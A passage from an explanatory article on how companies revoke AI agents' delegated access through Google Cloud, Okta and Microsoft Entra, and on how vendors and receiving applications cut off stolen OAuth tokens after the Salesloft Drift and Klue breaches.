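Google Cloud says its auth manager lets a company see which users have given agents access and revoke that access. Google does not say how quickly a revocation takes effect. An administrator can also remove an agent's permission to use an auth provider, much as in AgentCore.

Revoking a user's access there should stop the auth manager from renewing that user's tokens for services such as GitHub. Google Cloud doesn't say whether the auth manager also asks GitHub to cancel a token the agent already has. A company that needs to be sure should also revoke access at GitHub.

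The agent's own Google tokens are less of a problem, because the binding should make a copied token useless elsewhere even before anyone notices the theft. If hostile code runs inside the agent, an administrator can remove the agent's permissions, which Google's services check when a request arrives.

#### Okta

Okta's August 2026 announcement lists agent deactivation and a "kill switch" as features of Okta for AI Agents, the separate subscription, but not of Agent SSO, which is part of the ordinary plans. Agent SSO administrators can still change an agent's policy, and Okta should then refuse to issue new grants to the agent.

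Okta doesn't explain in its announcement how fast the kill switch works or whether it affects tokens other companies have issued. Stopping new grants at Okta wouldn't by itself cancel an access token the calendar has already issued. Okta describes its tokens as short-lived but doesn't say how long they last.

### Who can revoke access, and how it can come back

Maria can withdraw her consent at Google, which stops the agent from renewing its access to her calendar. The agent regains access if she approves another consent link. With Cross App Access, she has no consent to withdraw, so she has to ask an administrator to revoke the agent's access.

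A company can disable the agent for everyone. In Entra, the agent's sponsor can also do this without being an administrator. Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that a sponsor can't switch the agent back on and needs an owner or administrator to do it. This is sensible because it lets sponsors stop an agent quickly in an emergency without letting them restart it too soon.

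Disabling one Entra agent may not be enough, because a thief with the blueprint's credential can create another. A rule blocking all agents would keep the new one from getting tokens. Microsoft tells companies to replace a compromised agent's credentials before re-enabling it, since re-enabling it restores its access to tokens.

Deleting a blueprint also removes its agents. Microsoft keeps deleted blueprints for 30 days, after which nobody can restore them. Disabling the blueprint is therefore the safer first step while a company is still investigating.

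The vendor that stores the tokens can revoke them for all its customers at once, as Salesloft did on August 20. But its first notice also asked Drift administrators to reconnect Salesforce immediately. Each customer that did so gave Salesloft a new token to store, more than two weeks before Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5. Google said the attacks stopped on August 20, so there is no evidence that the thief took any of the new tokens. Still, a company shouldn't reconnect an agent until the vendor knows how the old tokens were stolen and has secured the storage for the new ones.

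The receiving application is in the strongest position, because it can refuse a token no matter who holds it and doesn't have to wait for the vendor to understand the problem. Klue, a company that collects information about its customers' competitors, suffered a similar theft in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). The attackers got into Klue's systems on June 11 and took its customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce and other services. Klue warned its customers on June 13 but didn't say which of them were affected. The security company Huntress began receiving extortion emails on June 16. Salesforce announced on June 17 that it had disabled the connection to Klue's app, and Klue's chief executive said a day later that Klue had revoked the affected tokens.

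However, Salesforce could cut off access only to its own service. Klue's customers had also connected services such as Google Drive, Slack and Zoom, and the tokens for each of those had to be cancelled separately.

An application can also keep blocking an agent after the immediate danger is over. By February 2026, Salesforce had restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but not to Drift. Clari + Salesloft has since announced that it will gradually retire Drift and refer its customers to another company's AI agents, which will need their own access.
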